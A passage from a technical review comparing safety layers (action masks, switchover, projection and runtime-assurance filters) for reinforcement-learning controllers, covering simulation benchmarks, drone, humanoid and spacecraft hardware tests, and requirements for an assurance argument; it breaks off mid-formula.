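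Other differences could also matter. The second study's policies had to choose when to act as well as what to do, and its PPO results come from one machine and one seed. Haroon and colleagues did not try PPO with a smaller penalty, the obvious next experiment.

A single system can also use both kinds of learning. Zhang and colleagues train the policy on-policy and the safety filter off-policy. The filter's training data retains old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations, so the filter can keep learning from them after the policy stops getting into such situations.

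## Simulation experiments comparing masks, switchover and projection

A designer with a verified recoverable set can enforce it with a mask, switchover or projection. All three rest on the same safety proof, so the choice depends on how well policies learn under each and how much computation each takes. Five studies published between 2020 and 2026 are relevant to this choice, but each omits at least one serious alternative.

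### Three safeguards on the same two tasks

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues gave all three kinds of safeguard the same recoverable set and trained policies on two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used DQN, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and the off-policy method Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3). They trained each combination with ten seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

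The benchmark includes switchover in a broader category called *replacement*, which covers any method that swaps a rejected proposal for a certified action, whether or not the two are close. In switchover, the backup controller supplies the new action. In the main comparison, however, the layer picked a certified action at random.

No safeguarded policy violated a constraint, but policies without a safeguard still violated constraints after their rewards had levelled off. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms, ahead of projection and masking.

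Most methods performed similarly on the pendulum. With discrete-action PPO, almost every version of replacement and projection finished with a score between −0.15 and −0.08. The exception was projection trained on executed actions, which scored −0.52 and still needed overrides on 28% of steps.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection puts the machine at the edge of what is certified, where few certified actions may remain at the next step. This may explain why a random acceptable action works better than the nearest one. After one projected step, for example, the car approaching a wall could only brake fully. In the benchmark, a few unsafe proposals in a row left the projection layer with very little room. Small numerical errors also sometimes left its optimiser without a solution, so projection needed its own fallback.

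Replacement overrode the policy much less often than projection did. For these two methods, the benchmark's intervention rate is the share of actions that the layer changed. For masks, it is the average size of the certified set divided by its size at the target state. The mask rate therefore rises when the mask leaves the policy more freedom, and it cannot be compared with the other two.

The success of random replacement is only indirect evidence about switchover. In an appendix, Krasowski and colleagues test replacement by the backup controller and count that version, with an intervention penalty, among the best methods. They think random replacement might still do better where certified actions are easy to sample. But their survey of earlier work includes an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which the backup's actions gave better results than random ones.

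### How the training record changed the ranking

The same benchmark compared the four ways of recording an override. Recording the proposed action with an intervention penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both replacement and projection. On the quadrotor, policies trained this way received more reward than the average policy trained without a safeguard.

Without the explicit penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. A penalty built into random replacement is a more likely explanation than action aliasing, which cannot explain the gap alone because all rejected proposals also have the same expected result under random replacement. Under projection, a policy that proposes an unsafe action still gets the nearest certified one, which may be almost as good as the best. Under random replacement, it gets an arbitrary action, which is usually worse than the one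 it could have chosen, so training discourages proposals outside the certified set. This would also explain why the explicit penalty helped projection most.

Training on the executed action, with or without also recording the proposed action and a penalty, improved performance with projection but worsened it with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the executed action itself. Performance worsened most clearly with PPO, which is consistent with PPO's assumption that its training data come from the current policy. They recommend penalising the proposed action where possible, and training on executed actions only with off-policy methods.

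The penalty was a constant, which in theory should do little for a deterministic policy such as TD3's. An average over five algorithms is a poor test of that prediction, because the other four explore or choose actions differently.

### The handicap of a box-shaped mask

The design of the continuous mask partly explains masking's low average. For DQN and discrete PPO, the mask removed uncertified actions, and Krasowski and colleagues report that this worked well. For TD3, SAC and continuous PPO, the mask used interval rescaling to map actions into a box that had to have the same centre as the full action range.

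Requiring the mask to be a box centred on the middle of the acceleration range can be very restrictive. The car's accelerations run from −5 to +2 m/s², so the box must be centred on −1.5. When the car is 20 m from the wall at 13 m/s, only accelerations from −5 to about −2.5 are certified. No box centred on −1.5 fits inside that interval, so the mask would allow no actions. Further from the wall, the certified accelerations might run from −5 to 0. The largest centred box is then −3 to 0, which rules out braking harder than 3 m/s².

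The condition probably matters less near the target state of a balancing task, where the certified actions lie more evenly around the middle of the range. The box mask did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues asked for more general mask shapes before anyone drew conclusions about continuous masking.

### Masks with better shapes

In 2024, Stolz and colleagues, a team that included three authors of that benchmark, tested the ray, generator and distributional masks. They compared them with random replacement and with ordinary PPO on four tasks:

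- **Seeker:** a point moves across a plane to a goal, with a circular obstacle in the way. On average, the mask permitted 70% of the range of actions.
- **Planar quadrotor:** a drone with two separately controlled rotors holds its position. The mask permitted 28%.
- **Three-dimensional quadrotor:** a drone with 12 state variables and four action components holds its position. The mask permitted 25%.
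- **Walker:** a simulated two-legged robot walks with six powered joints, under a limit on their combined power. About 8% of the possible actions obey the limit.

On the first three tasks, the mask kept the machine safe. The walker's mask enforced only the power limit, so the robot could still fall over. Every method used PPO with ten seeds, and each was tuned separately, which makes the comparison fairer than many. The table gives the average return in tests after training, where higher is better. The quadrotor scores apparently run from −1 (far from the target) to 0.

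| Method | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

On the quadrotors, the masks and random replacement performed about equally well, with differences similar in size to the variation between runs. On the other two tasks, the masks performed clearly better.

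In the seeker task, the policy with random replacement often reached the goal during training but not in tests, where none of its ten example runs got there. Stolz and colleagues attribute the change to testing the policy without exploration noise, which had apparently been helping it get round the obstacle.

They suggest, from the seeker and quadrotor results, that masking beats replacement when the permitted set is a large enough share of all actions. The walker does not fit this rule, because the masks earned six to eight times as much as replacement even though its permitted share was the smallest of the four. The type of task may matter more. A hovering drone can correct its position after one random certified action, whereas a walking robot has to coordinate six joints continuously and may fall.

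Ordinary PPO scored badly on the walker because each episode ended when an action broke the power limit. Without the limit, it reached a return of 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions would have been permitted. The ray mask achieved about 89% of this unrestricted return while obeying the limit at every step. Its lead over the generator mask is less certain because both returns varied widely (standard deviations of 993 and 703). The generator mask also required the policy to output 36 numbers to control six joints. In early trials with 12 numbers, it did better than the ray mask.

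### The computing time of continuous masks

Training with a mask took longer than ordinary PPO on every task. The table gives training times as multiples of PPO's:

| Method | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 18 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | 19 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | 16 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Distributional mask | 36 | 3.9 | 6.3 | about 170 |

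The training-time multiples for the seeker are large mainly because the task is so simple. Ordinary PPO finished in under 3 minutes and the generator mask in 42. The distributional mask is a more serious problem, because its long random walks would have made a single training run for the walker's six joints last about 60 hours.

According to Stolz and colleagues, most of the extra time goes into computing the permitted set. Random replacement also needs that set, so it saves little time. Switchover to a fixed backup requires only a check of the proposed action and could take much less computation, but their experiments include neither switchover nor projection. Their rewards also have no intervention penalty, which was the most useful addition in the earlier benchmark, so the masks outperformed a fairly weak form of override.

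### Projection inside or outside the policy

Projection with suitable penalties is a stronger competitor. In 2025, Markgraf and colleagues tested it both as part of the environment and as the last layer of the policy. Their tasks were a pendulum, the planar quadrotor, the seeker, and heating a building, where the controller keeps the temperature near a set point while trying to reduce the electricity bill. They used TD3 and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a basic on-policy method with a stochastic policy, and trained seven policies for each version.

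With A2C, projection in the environment and projection inside the policy gave the same returns, as expected from the proof described earlier. With TD3, projection in the environment clearly did better on the quadrotor, the building and the seeker, where several runs with projection inside the policy failed to converge. Projection inside the policy did slightly better on the pendulum.

This agrees with the earlier analysis of action aliasing, in which the loss of information is unavoidable only when projection is inside the policy.

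Markgraf and colleagues then added a penalty to the environment version by subtracting the squared correction from the reward. For the policy version, they tried two remedies, the direct loss on the correction and the penalty critic described earlier. Both policy remedies improved TD3 on all four tasks and dealt with the failures to converge. In the statistical tests, at least one of them matched or beat the penalised environment version on each task.

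That comparison is slightly biased towards projection in the policy. The main results show each remedy at the best of four penalty weights, and projection in the policy was tested with two remedies, so its best result came from eight settings, compared with four for projection in the environment. Projection in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, with the smallest increase on the seeker and the largest on the quadrotor and the building. For most designers, it is sensible to start with projection in the environment because it works with an unmodified learning algorithm.

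The best remedy depended on whether safety conflicted with performance. On the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where they did not conflict, the penalty critic did better because it can lead the policy into the interior of the certified set. On the seeker, the direct loss did better. The shortest route there passes close to the obstacle, so the best safe action is often on the boundary of the set, and the direct loss pushes proposals only as far as that boundary.

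Penalties could also hurt performance. On the pendulum, larger penalty weights sharply reduced TD3's return when projection was part of the environment. Penalties greatly improved A2C's results on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly improved them in the building, but made them slightly worse on the seeker. Markgraf and colleagues note that A2C was already doing well on the seeker without a penalty, which left little to gain.

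### Masks against penalties as the list of actions grows

In these studies, the main alternative to masking discrete actions is penalizing the learner for choosing an invalid one. The game ignores the invalid action, and the learner loses a turn.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two in 2020, in a small strategy game where a worker gathers resources and carries them back to base. The policy first selects one square of the map, which must contain a unit it controls. There are usually only two such units, so larger maps offer many more invalid choices. The mask covered only the selection of units and attack targets, so the policy could still make other mistakes, such as giving a worker an impossible direction. They trained the policy with PPO for 500,000 steps, using four seeds. The policy earned one point when a worker collected a resource and another when the worker returned it to base, and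 a score of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Best score with a penalty | Score with the mask | Score after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

The penalty column shows the best of four settings: 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per invalid action. A penalty of 0.01 matched the mask on the smallest map, but no setting worked on the three larger ones. On those maps, the learner took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps to find its first reward with penalties, whereas with the mask it found one within about 400 steps on every map.

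On the 10 × 10 map, policies that lost 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action eventually stopped selecting invalid squares, but they also gathered nothing. They had learned to avoid penalties before learning that any action could earn a reward. A large penalty for unsafe actions could similarly teach a robot to stand still.

Although Huang and Ontañón describe the mask's learning speed as roughly the same on all maps, the masked policy needed 9% of the training steps to solve the task on the smallest map and 18% on the largest. This share only doubled, while the chance of picking a valid square at random fell by a factor of 36. Naive masking, the mistake described earlier, raised the share for the largest map to 49%.

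### Suppressed actions in longer training

Unmasked training may have failed in that game partly because the training was short. In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents for far longer on the survival game Craftax, a simpler version called Craftax-Classic, and an 11-action corridor from the game collection MiniHack. For each game, they tried a feedforward network, a recurrent network and a hybrid of two designs for handling long sequences, each with four seeds.

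Without a mask, the policies almost stopped choosing rare but essential actions, as their theorem on suppression predicts. In the corridor, the probability of opening a door where that was possible fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. In Craftax, the probability of descending a staircase stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, and early in training fewer than 15% of the chosen actions were valid. With a mask, the policies chose each of the two actions with probability at least about 0.5 wherever it was valid.

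The unmasked policies eventually relearned what the action was for, once they had reached enough staircases by chance. Their final Craftax scores were only 4% to 12% below those of masked policies. In Craftax-Classic, the unmasked hybrid network finished slightly ahead, with 19.2 against 18.9. In the corridor, the hybrid network needed 84% of its training frames to reach a score of 1 without a mask and 63% with one. Over a long enough run, the mask mainly saved time, which would still matter a great deal on a physical robot that cannot train for 100 million steps.

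### Policies without their masks

Masked policies can become dependent on their masks, just as policies trained with overrides can become dependent on an RTA layer. In the strategy game, Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, and the policies kept between 43% and 84% of their score. Huang and Ontañón describe this as useful behaviour, and the policies did better than those trained with penalties. On the two largest maps, however, the policies selected an invalid square on at least 150 of a possible 200 turns. They scored points only because these mistakes were harmless, and would have crashed almost immediately if an invalid action had meant driving into a wall.

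The loss was even larger in Craftax, where the masked policies of Zabounidis and colleagues fell from 30–46 points to −0.9 with all three networks. Their table lists this result under predicted masks, but these policies were not trained to predict masks, so it is not entirely clear what replaced the true mask. In the corridor, scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this failure to the correlation between the network's features in valid and invalid states, which they also measured. The correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0 under a mask, but fell to about 0.4 when the network also had to predict the mask.

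Without a mask, the correlation for descending fell even further, to about 0.3. Zabounidis and colleagues call this a by-product of the policy's collapse. A simpler explanation is that an unmasked policy gains from descending only on a staircase, so training favors learning to recognize staircases.

The table shows how well the predicted masks worked in Craftax. The last two columns describe the same policies, which trained with the true mask and also learned to predict it.

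| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask only | Trained to predict, true mask in use | Trained to predict, predicted mask in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The hybrid network scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its predicted mask, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of a policy that never had a mask. The network with a predicted mask therefore performed about as well as ordinary training would have made it anyway. A predicted mask also has the advantage that engineers can inspect and correct the predictions.

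The prediction task also raised the hybrid network's score with the true mask from 45.6 to 48.8, but neither of the other networks improved. The choice of training loss for the predictor had a larger effect. With predicted masks, the hybrid network scored only 21.2 when the predictor was trained with focal loss, which ignores how the policy would use each prediction. That was about half its score with the policy-based weighting.

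### What the comparisons support

For discrete actions, a mask is the better choice when exact rules for valid actions are available, and its advantage over penalties grows with the number of invalid actions. Most of the evidence for this comes from games in which an invalid action wastes a turn, so it concerns learning speed more than safety. The safety evidence for discrete masks in these five studies comes from DQN and discrete PPO on two balancing tasks.

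Replacing a continuous range of actions with a few discrete ones can itself reduce performance. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2022 driving study in which a policy with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection, possibly because the masked policy had only three actions. They also cite a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control in which the agent learned slightly faster with a mask than with projection.

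The studies do not establish a general ranking of the methods for continuous actions. Random replacement beat a box mask and projection in the 2022 benchmark, and better masks equalled or beat random replacement in 2024. None of the studies compared those better masks with penalised projection or penalised switchover. Stolz et al. and Markgraf et al. used the same planar quadrotor model but different learning algorithms, so their results cannot be combined to make that comparison.

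The evidence that an intervention penalty helps projection is firmer, since the benefit appeared in two studies and with several algorithms. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because overlapping teams centred on the Technical University of Munich produced the research on continuous masks, the 2022 benchmark and the work on projection, and reused tasks and methods for computing recoverable sets.

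Krasowski and colleagues argue that results on small tasks are likely to carry over to real machines, because engineers often verify a complex machine through a simpler model with an added disturbance. This is a good argument about the safety check but a less convincing one about learning, because the policy still has to control the full machine, with all its sensors and joints, and a different safeguard might then work best. The disturbances in the simulations also stayed within the limits that the safety checks allowed for, so the absence of violations confirms that the software worked but does not show what happens when the model is wrong.

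Balancing tasks are also unusually easy for safeguards, because the target state lies in the middle of the recoverable set and a policy that balances well rarely comes near the boundary. On the seeker task, where the best route runs beside an obstacle, penalties no longer helped A2C, and the ranking of the two remedies for TD3 reversed. Driving a car in traffic or moving a robot through a crowded warehouse is more like the seeker task than like balancing a pendulum.

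## Hardware tests and systems in service

A test on a physical machine can show that a safety layer works, that it works with a learned policy in control, or that training with it produced a better policy. Most hardware tests support only one of these claims. For example, a backup that has rescued human pilots may never have been used with a learned policy.

### How few tests leave the simulator

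Tests on hardware are still rare, at least in spaceflight. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to satellites, landers, rovers and their missions. They assigned each paper to one category:

| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Control hardware connected to a simulation | 5 |
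| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with randomised or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The review covers all uses of reinforcement learning in spaceflight, and only 14 of its papers, about 7%, are in the categories that involve hardware or flight software. Papers that test a safety layer on hardware are therefore even rarer.

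A physical experiment may not involve the learned policy at all. In one formation-flying study, eight vehicles floated on air cushions to imitate weightlessness but followed trajectories computed in advance. Hardware can also change the results. On a platform turned by reaction wheels, the ranking of several controllers varied with noise and unmodeled dynamics. Rankings from simulation, including those in the two previous sections, may therefore not hold on real machines.

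One of the physical tests used an action mask with a policy that planned the moves of a single module in a satellite that can rearrange its own parts. The mask removed moves that would break the safety rules. Lu and colleagues conclude that tests on an electromagnetic rig support the planner's feasibility. This is some evidence that a mask can work with a learned policy on hardware, but the policy chose from a list of moves, which is much easier to mask than continuous thrust or steering.

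Much of the work on cars is also confined to simulation, even though cars are cheaper to test than satellites. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to help a car drift around bends. The policy outputs a path curvature and an estimate of the road's friction, a safety filter adjusts the curvature, and a conventional controller sets the steering and driving force. They tested the system in a vehicle simulator and proposed using F1Tenth, a platform of small-scale racing cars, as a future step.

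That step matters because the conventional controller took 0.048 seconds on average to compute each command on a laptop and had to produce a new one every 0.05 seconds. Unlike a simulator, a drifting car can't be paused when a calculation runs late. The filter also looks only ten points ahead and doesn't require that the car be able to recover from the last one. Even with the filter on, the car strayed far enough from its path early in training to end episodes.

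Zhou and colleagues suggest that, after enough training, engineers could leave out the filter to save computing time. The simulated quadrotor results described earlier are a reason for caution, because every policy in that study broke constraints once the filter was off.

### Real flights with a small drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues provide the clearest hardware evidence about *training* under a safety layer. They trained policies in a simulator with randomised dynamics and added noise, then flew them on a real Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone had to fly a horizontal figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. The filter's constraints kept it within 0.95 m of the centre in each direction and limited its tilt to about 14 degrees.

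A motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The policy proposed a tilt 25 times a second, and the filter checked each proposal by planning ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. Each controller made five flights from the same starting point. The highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Return in flight | Change in commands | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 263.5 | 237 | 48% |
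| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 144 | 14% |
| Filtered, penalty weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 235 | 12% |
| Filtered, penalty weight 1 | 316.1 | 200 | 6% |
| Filtered, penalty weight 10 | 305.5 | 154 | 3% |

The best filtered policy's return was 20% higher than that of the ordinary policy trained without a violation penalty, but less than 1.5% higher than that of the ordinary policy trained with one. Its commands also changed 39% more than the penalised policy's. The difference in return between the filtered and penalised policies, 4.4, was no larger than the standard deviation across the penalised policy's five flights. The flights therefore support including some safety signal in training, but they are weak evidence that the signal has to come from a filter.

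Filtering had a clearer advantage during training, where it reduced violations, though they still occurred on 3% to 12% of steps, compared with about 0.2% in the earlier simulations. The randomised dynamics and added noise probably caused errors in the simulated drone outside the range that the filter allowed for, and the researchers had again softened the constraints.

### A model-error limit below the largest error

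A filter of this kind needs an assumed limit on how far the machine's next state can be from the predicted one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127 on the real drone. Because there were many outliers, they set the limit at the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was 0.052. The limit was therefore less than half the largest error they had already measured.

An error limit set three standard deviations above the mean falls short of the hard guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues describe, which allows no exceptions to the model. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one step in 740 would exceed the limit, or about one every two flights, since each flight had 375 steps. The share could be larger if there were many outliers. For an arbitrary distribution, the mean and standard deviation alone show only that it is no more than 10%.

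The safety proof does not cover a step in which the error exceeds the limit, though the drone may be far enough from any boundary to avoid a violation. Using the largest measured error as the limit would have been safer, but it would have left the drone less room to fly in a space only 1.9 m wide. Even that limit would have covered only the conditions in which the researchers had measured errors.

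The table of flight results lists returns and smoothness but not the number of violations during flight. The flights are therefore better evidence of how well the policies flew the drone than of how reliably the filter protected it.

### A humanoid robot without its filter

Yang and colleagues used *CBF-RL* to train policies with a filter and a safety reward, then tested them without the filter on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot.

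On an obstacle course, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera. Its velocity command would have led it into them, but the policy changed its speed and direction to avoid them. The robot then climbed wooden stairs with steps 14 cm high. It had no camera view of the stairs, so it had to judge the height of the steps from its joint positions and movements. It also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

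The most informative test used steps 30 cm high. The robot climbed them with a policy trained using *CBF-RL*, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without it. Yang and colleagues do not report success rates for these runs, so the tests show that the robot can do these things but not how often it fails.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from filtering, because the comparison policy had neither the filter nor the safety reward. In simulated navigation without a runtime filter, 51% of runs succeeded after ordinary training, 92% after training with the safety reward alone, and 93% after training with both the reward and the filter. Most of the gain there seems to have come from the reward. For the stairs, the researchers also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised the force on the swinging foot, which may have helped.

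### Drones in place of spacecraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory has tested a learned controller and an RTA layer together, using drones to imitate spacecraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), one spacecraft has to fly around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. The researchers trained the policies with PPO and without an RTA layer. In some tests, a projection filter then enforced limits on speed and distance, including almost the same distance-dependent speed limit as in the docking study.

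In six of the nine runs, the policy and the filter received only simulated states, and the drone followed the resulting path. These *open-loop* runs show what the manoeuvre looks like, but the policy and filter never had to respond to the real drone. In the other three runs, which were *closed-loop*, the policy and filter received the drone's measured position and speed.

In one of the open-loop runs, the filter often slowed the spacecraft, whose policy had been trained without the filter. The spacecraft used less fuel but did not inspect every point. Training with the filter is meant to reduce this kind of mismatch between policy and safety layer.

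To test the filter on its own, the researchers replaced the policy with a conventional controller that steered straight towards the other spacecraft. The filter was supposed to keep the two at least 10 m apart. In the open-loop run, the simulated spacecraft stayed outside this distance, but the drone following it did not. In the closed-loop run, both crossed the boundary and then stayed close to it. The filter prevented a direct approach to the target but did not enforce its constraint.

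The scale of the experiment made this test unusually hard. The laboratory represented 65 m in space by 1 m, so a drone that was 1.5 cm out of place appeared to be a spacecraft about 1 m out of place. The constraints explain how much this matters. At a distance of $d$ metres, the collision constraint limits the approach speed to

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.078\,(d-10)},$$

while the separate speed limit is about $0.2 + 0.00205\,d$. The collision constraint becomes the stricter of the two only in the last 31 cm, which is less than 5 mm in the laboratory. A small error in the drone's position could use up that distance. The printed formula is also undefined inside 10 m, where it would need the square root of a negative number, so the software presumably handled that case separately.

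Dunlap and colleagues recommend a filter that allows for disturbances, which would need a buffer at least as large as the scaled errors. For example, a 5 cm error in the drone's position would, when scaled, require a buffer of more than 3 m.

The learned policy also behaved differently in the closed loop, where its thrust commands changed rapidly in response to noisy measurements. It made 2.5 to 5 decisions per second, compared with one every ten seconds in training, which may have made the problem worse. After one orbit, it steered the drone towards the laboratory wall.

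A second RTA layer, which protects the laboratory's drones using a model of their own motion, then intervened and prevented a collision. This happened once with the spacecraft filter off and once with it on. The spacecraft filter was not designed to prevent such collisions, because its outer limit of 1,000 m, or about 15 m at laboratory scale, was far beyond the wall.

These two unplanned interventions are direct evidence that a safety layer can protect a physical machine from a learned policy. They also show why the constraints have to describe the machine's actual surroundings. The original results are less favourable than *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This later overview of the programme says that the closed-loop tests showed the system staying on task "while adhering to safety constraints".

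### Backups on piloted aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-known RTA system in regular service. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, one of whom had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

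This is strong evidence that an automatic backup can work outside the laboratory, but Auto GCAS is not guaranteed to prevent every crash. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third, so it acts as late as possible. The number of rescues does not give its failure rate, which would also require a count of the crashes it should have prevented but did not.

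The record with human pilots may not apply to learned policies. A pilot normally tries to avoid the ground and needs the system only after a rare mistake. A learned policy may need it far more often, as in the simulations where the RTA layer overrode a large share of steps. A backup that works well as a last resort could be less reliable if it had to act every few seconds, because each intervention is another chance for an error in the model or the sensors to cause a failure.

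In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a full-sized F-16 modified to test new control software, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, as part of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controller off but did not need to during the dogfights, so the flights tested the controllers more than the backup. A safety pilot can recognise dangers that an automatic monitor was not programmed to detect, but may react too slowly to a sudden one.

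### Safe mode and space hardware

Most spacecraft already have a backup called *safe mode*, which responds to a fault by charging the batteries from the solar panels and trying to restore contact with the ground. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues call it a rudimentary form of RTA. It is rudimentary partly because it responds only after a fault has happened.

Safe mode may not be enough near another spacecraft, since a vehicle with charged batteries and a working radio can still drift into its neighbour. One of the constraints the programme developed requires that, if the spacecraft loses the use of its thrusters, its natural motion will not cause a collision over an extended period.

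The programme also tested whether the software could run on the slow processors that spacecraft use. The neural networks and most versions of the RTA layer took at most 2 milliseconds per decision on both commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, which is about 2% of the available time at ten decisions a second. The RTA layer also ran faster when the policy's proposed actions were already safe. These results show that the calculations are fast enough, but not that the spacecraft model or the constraints are correct.

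In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick, rather than a learned policy, turned a mock spacecraft while the RTA layer kept its sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone, such as the area around the Sun. The result is relevant to learned policies because the layer is designed to work with any controller, although a person may not expose the same weaknesses as a neural network that issues thousands of commands.

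In the programme's prototype interface, operators can change the limits, rank the constraints or switch them off while the spacecraft is operating. This is useful when a mission changes, but if an operator switches off a constraint, the safety layer no longer protects against the danger that constraint covered.

### Learned controllers in orbit

The review by Lu and colleagues includes three papers on orbital tests, but these describe only two separate demonstrations. The papers do not cover an earlier experiment on the European satellite OPS-SAT, which tested software and data connections but never gave a learned policy control of the satellite.

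In the first demonstration, a policy trained only in simulation turned the small satellite InnoCube by changing the speed of its reaction wheels. All seven of its manoeuvres ended within 1 degree of the target on each axis, compared with three of seven for the satellite's conventional controller. That is a good result for such a policy, but seven successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 35%. The conventional controller was included for context, so the comparison does not show that the learned one is generally better. Pointing accuracy also does not test a safeguard, because a backup does not need to intervene when the policy performs well.

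The second demonstration used Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. A learned policy moved it away from its dock. The robot travelled less than the intended 0.5 m, but its final position and orientation met the success criteria. On the first attempt to return to the dock, the robot went into a safe recovery. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

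The Astrobee test included a real intervention in orbit, and the robot was able to continue afterwards. However, Lu and colleagues explicitly attribute only the undocking manoeuvre to the learned policy, so the intervention may not have been a response to a command from that policy. They call for future studies to report how much authority the learned policy has, any safety interventions, and what the backup did.

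## What an assurance argument must show

With runtime assurance or a verified mask, engineers have to show that everything the safety layer relies on is correct, rather than prove that the policy itself is safe. This replaces one very hard proof with several easier ones, which is a good trade for most problems. Hobbs and colleagues describe a direct proof that a neural network would always dock a simulated spacecraft moving in two dimensions, and never at an unsafe speed. They add that such proofs still work only for small sets of observations and actions and for fairly simple dynamics.

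### The list of constraints

A safety layer protects only against the dangers its designers specified. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, tested a filter for a spacecraft that inspects another. The filter enforces six limits on distance and speed, and its model assumes that the spacecraft always points at its target. If the target passes in front of the Sun, the spacecraft points its camera at the Sun too, and the filter does not prevent this.

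The usual remedy is a hazard analysis, in which engineers work through what could go wrong before they write any formulas. The spacecraft programme that Hobbs and colleagues describe began this way. Its constraints also cover Sun exposure, temperature, battery charge, fuel and contact with the ground. The exact meaning of some requirements still changed as the team built different RTA layers, so a requirement such as "do not manoeuvre aggressively" needs a more precise definition before it can serve as a constraint.

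Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a car must brake at 3 m/s² or more to stop before a wall, but at no more than 2 m/s² to avoid being hit by the truck behind. Each constraint has certified actions, but no action satisfies both. Engineers therefore have to compute the recoverable set for all the constraints together, because the overlap of separately verified sets may contain states from which the controller cannot satisfy every constraint.

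### A model that covers the real machine

Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if its predictions cover everything the real machine can do that matters for safety. A filter whose model is not conformant can be worse than no filter. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a conventional projection filter on a simulated pole on a cart. The filter used linear equations, while the simulator used the full nonlinear ones. In one test with heavily disturbed commands, the system broke its constraints on 68% of steps with the filter and 23% without it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the filter's short prediction horizon, but the mismatch in equations probably contributed.

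Engineers usually measure the model's error, as in the drone flights described earlier, and design the monitor to allow for it as a disturbance. Repeating the measurement during operation can show that the model is out of date, for instance because the brakes have worn. If engineers can't bound the errors, Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods.

### Sensors and monitor

A monitor can use the correct formula for stopping distance and still get the wrong answer if its speed reading is wrong. Suppose a car is 16 m from a wall, can brake at 5 m/s² and is moving at 13 m/s, but its speed sensor reads 12 m/s. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of 14.4 m, which is less than the 16 m available. The car actually needs 16.9 m, so even full braking from that moment ends in a collision at 3 m/s.

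One remedy is for the monitor to check every state consistent with the sensor's known error, including the highest plausible speed. Another is to compare independent sensors, because if the policy and the monitor share one faulty sensor, the same error may lead the policy to propose a dangerous action and the monitor to accept it.

The monitor itself may also contain a mistake, and one wrong sign is enough. Dunlap and colleagues print their collision constraint in this form:

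$$\sqrt{2a_{\max}(d - d_{\min})} + v \ge 0,$$

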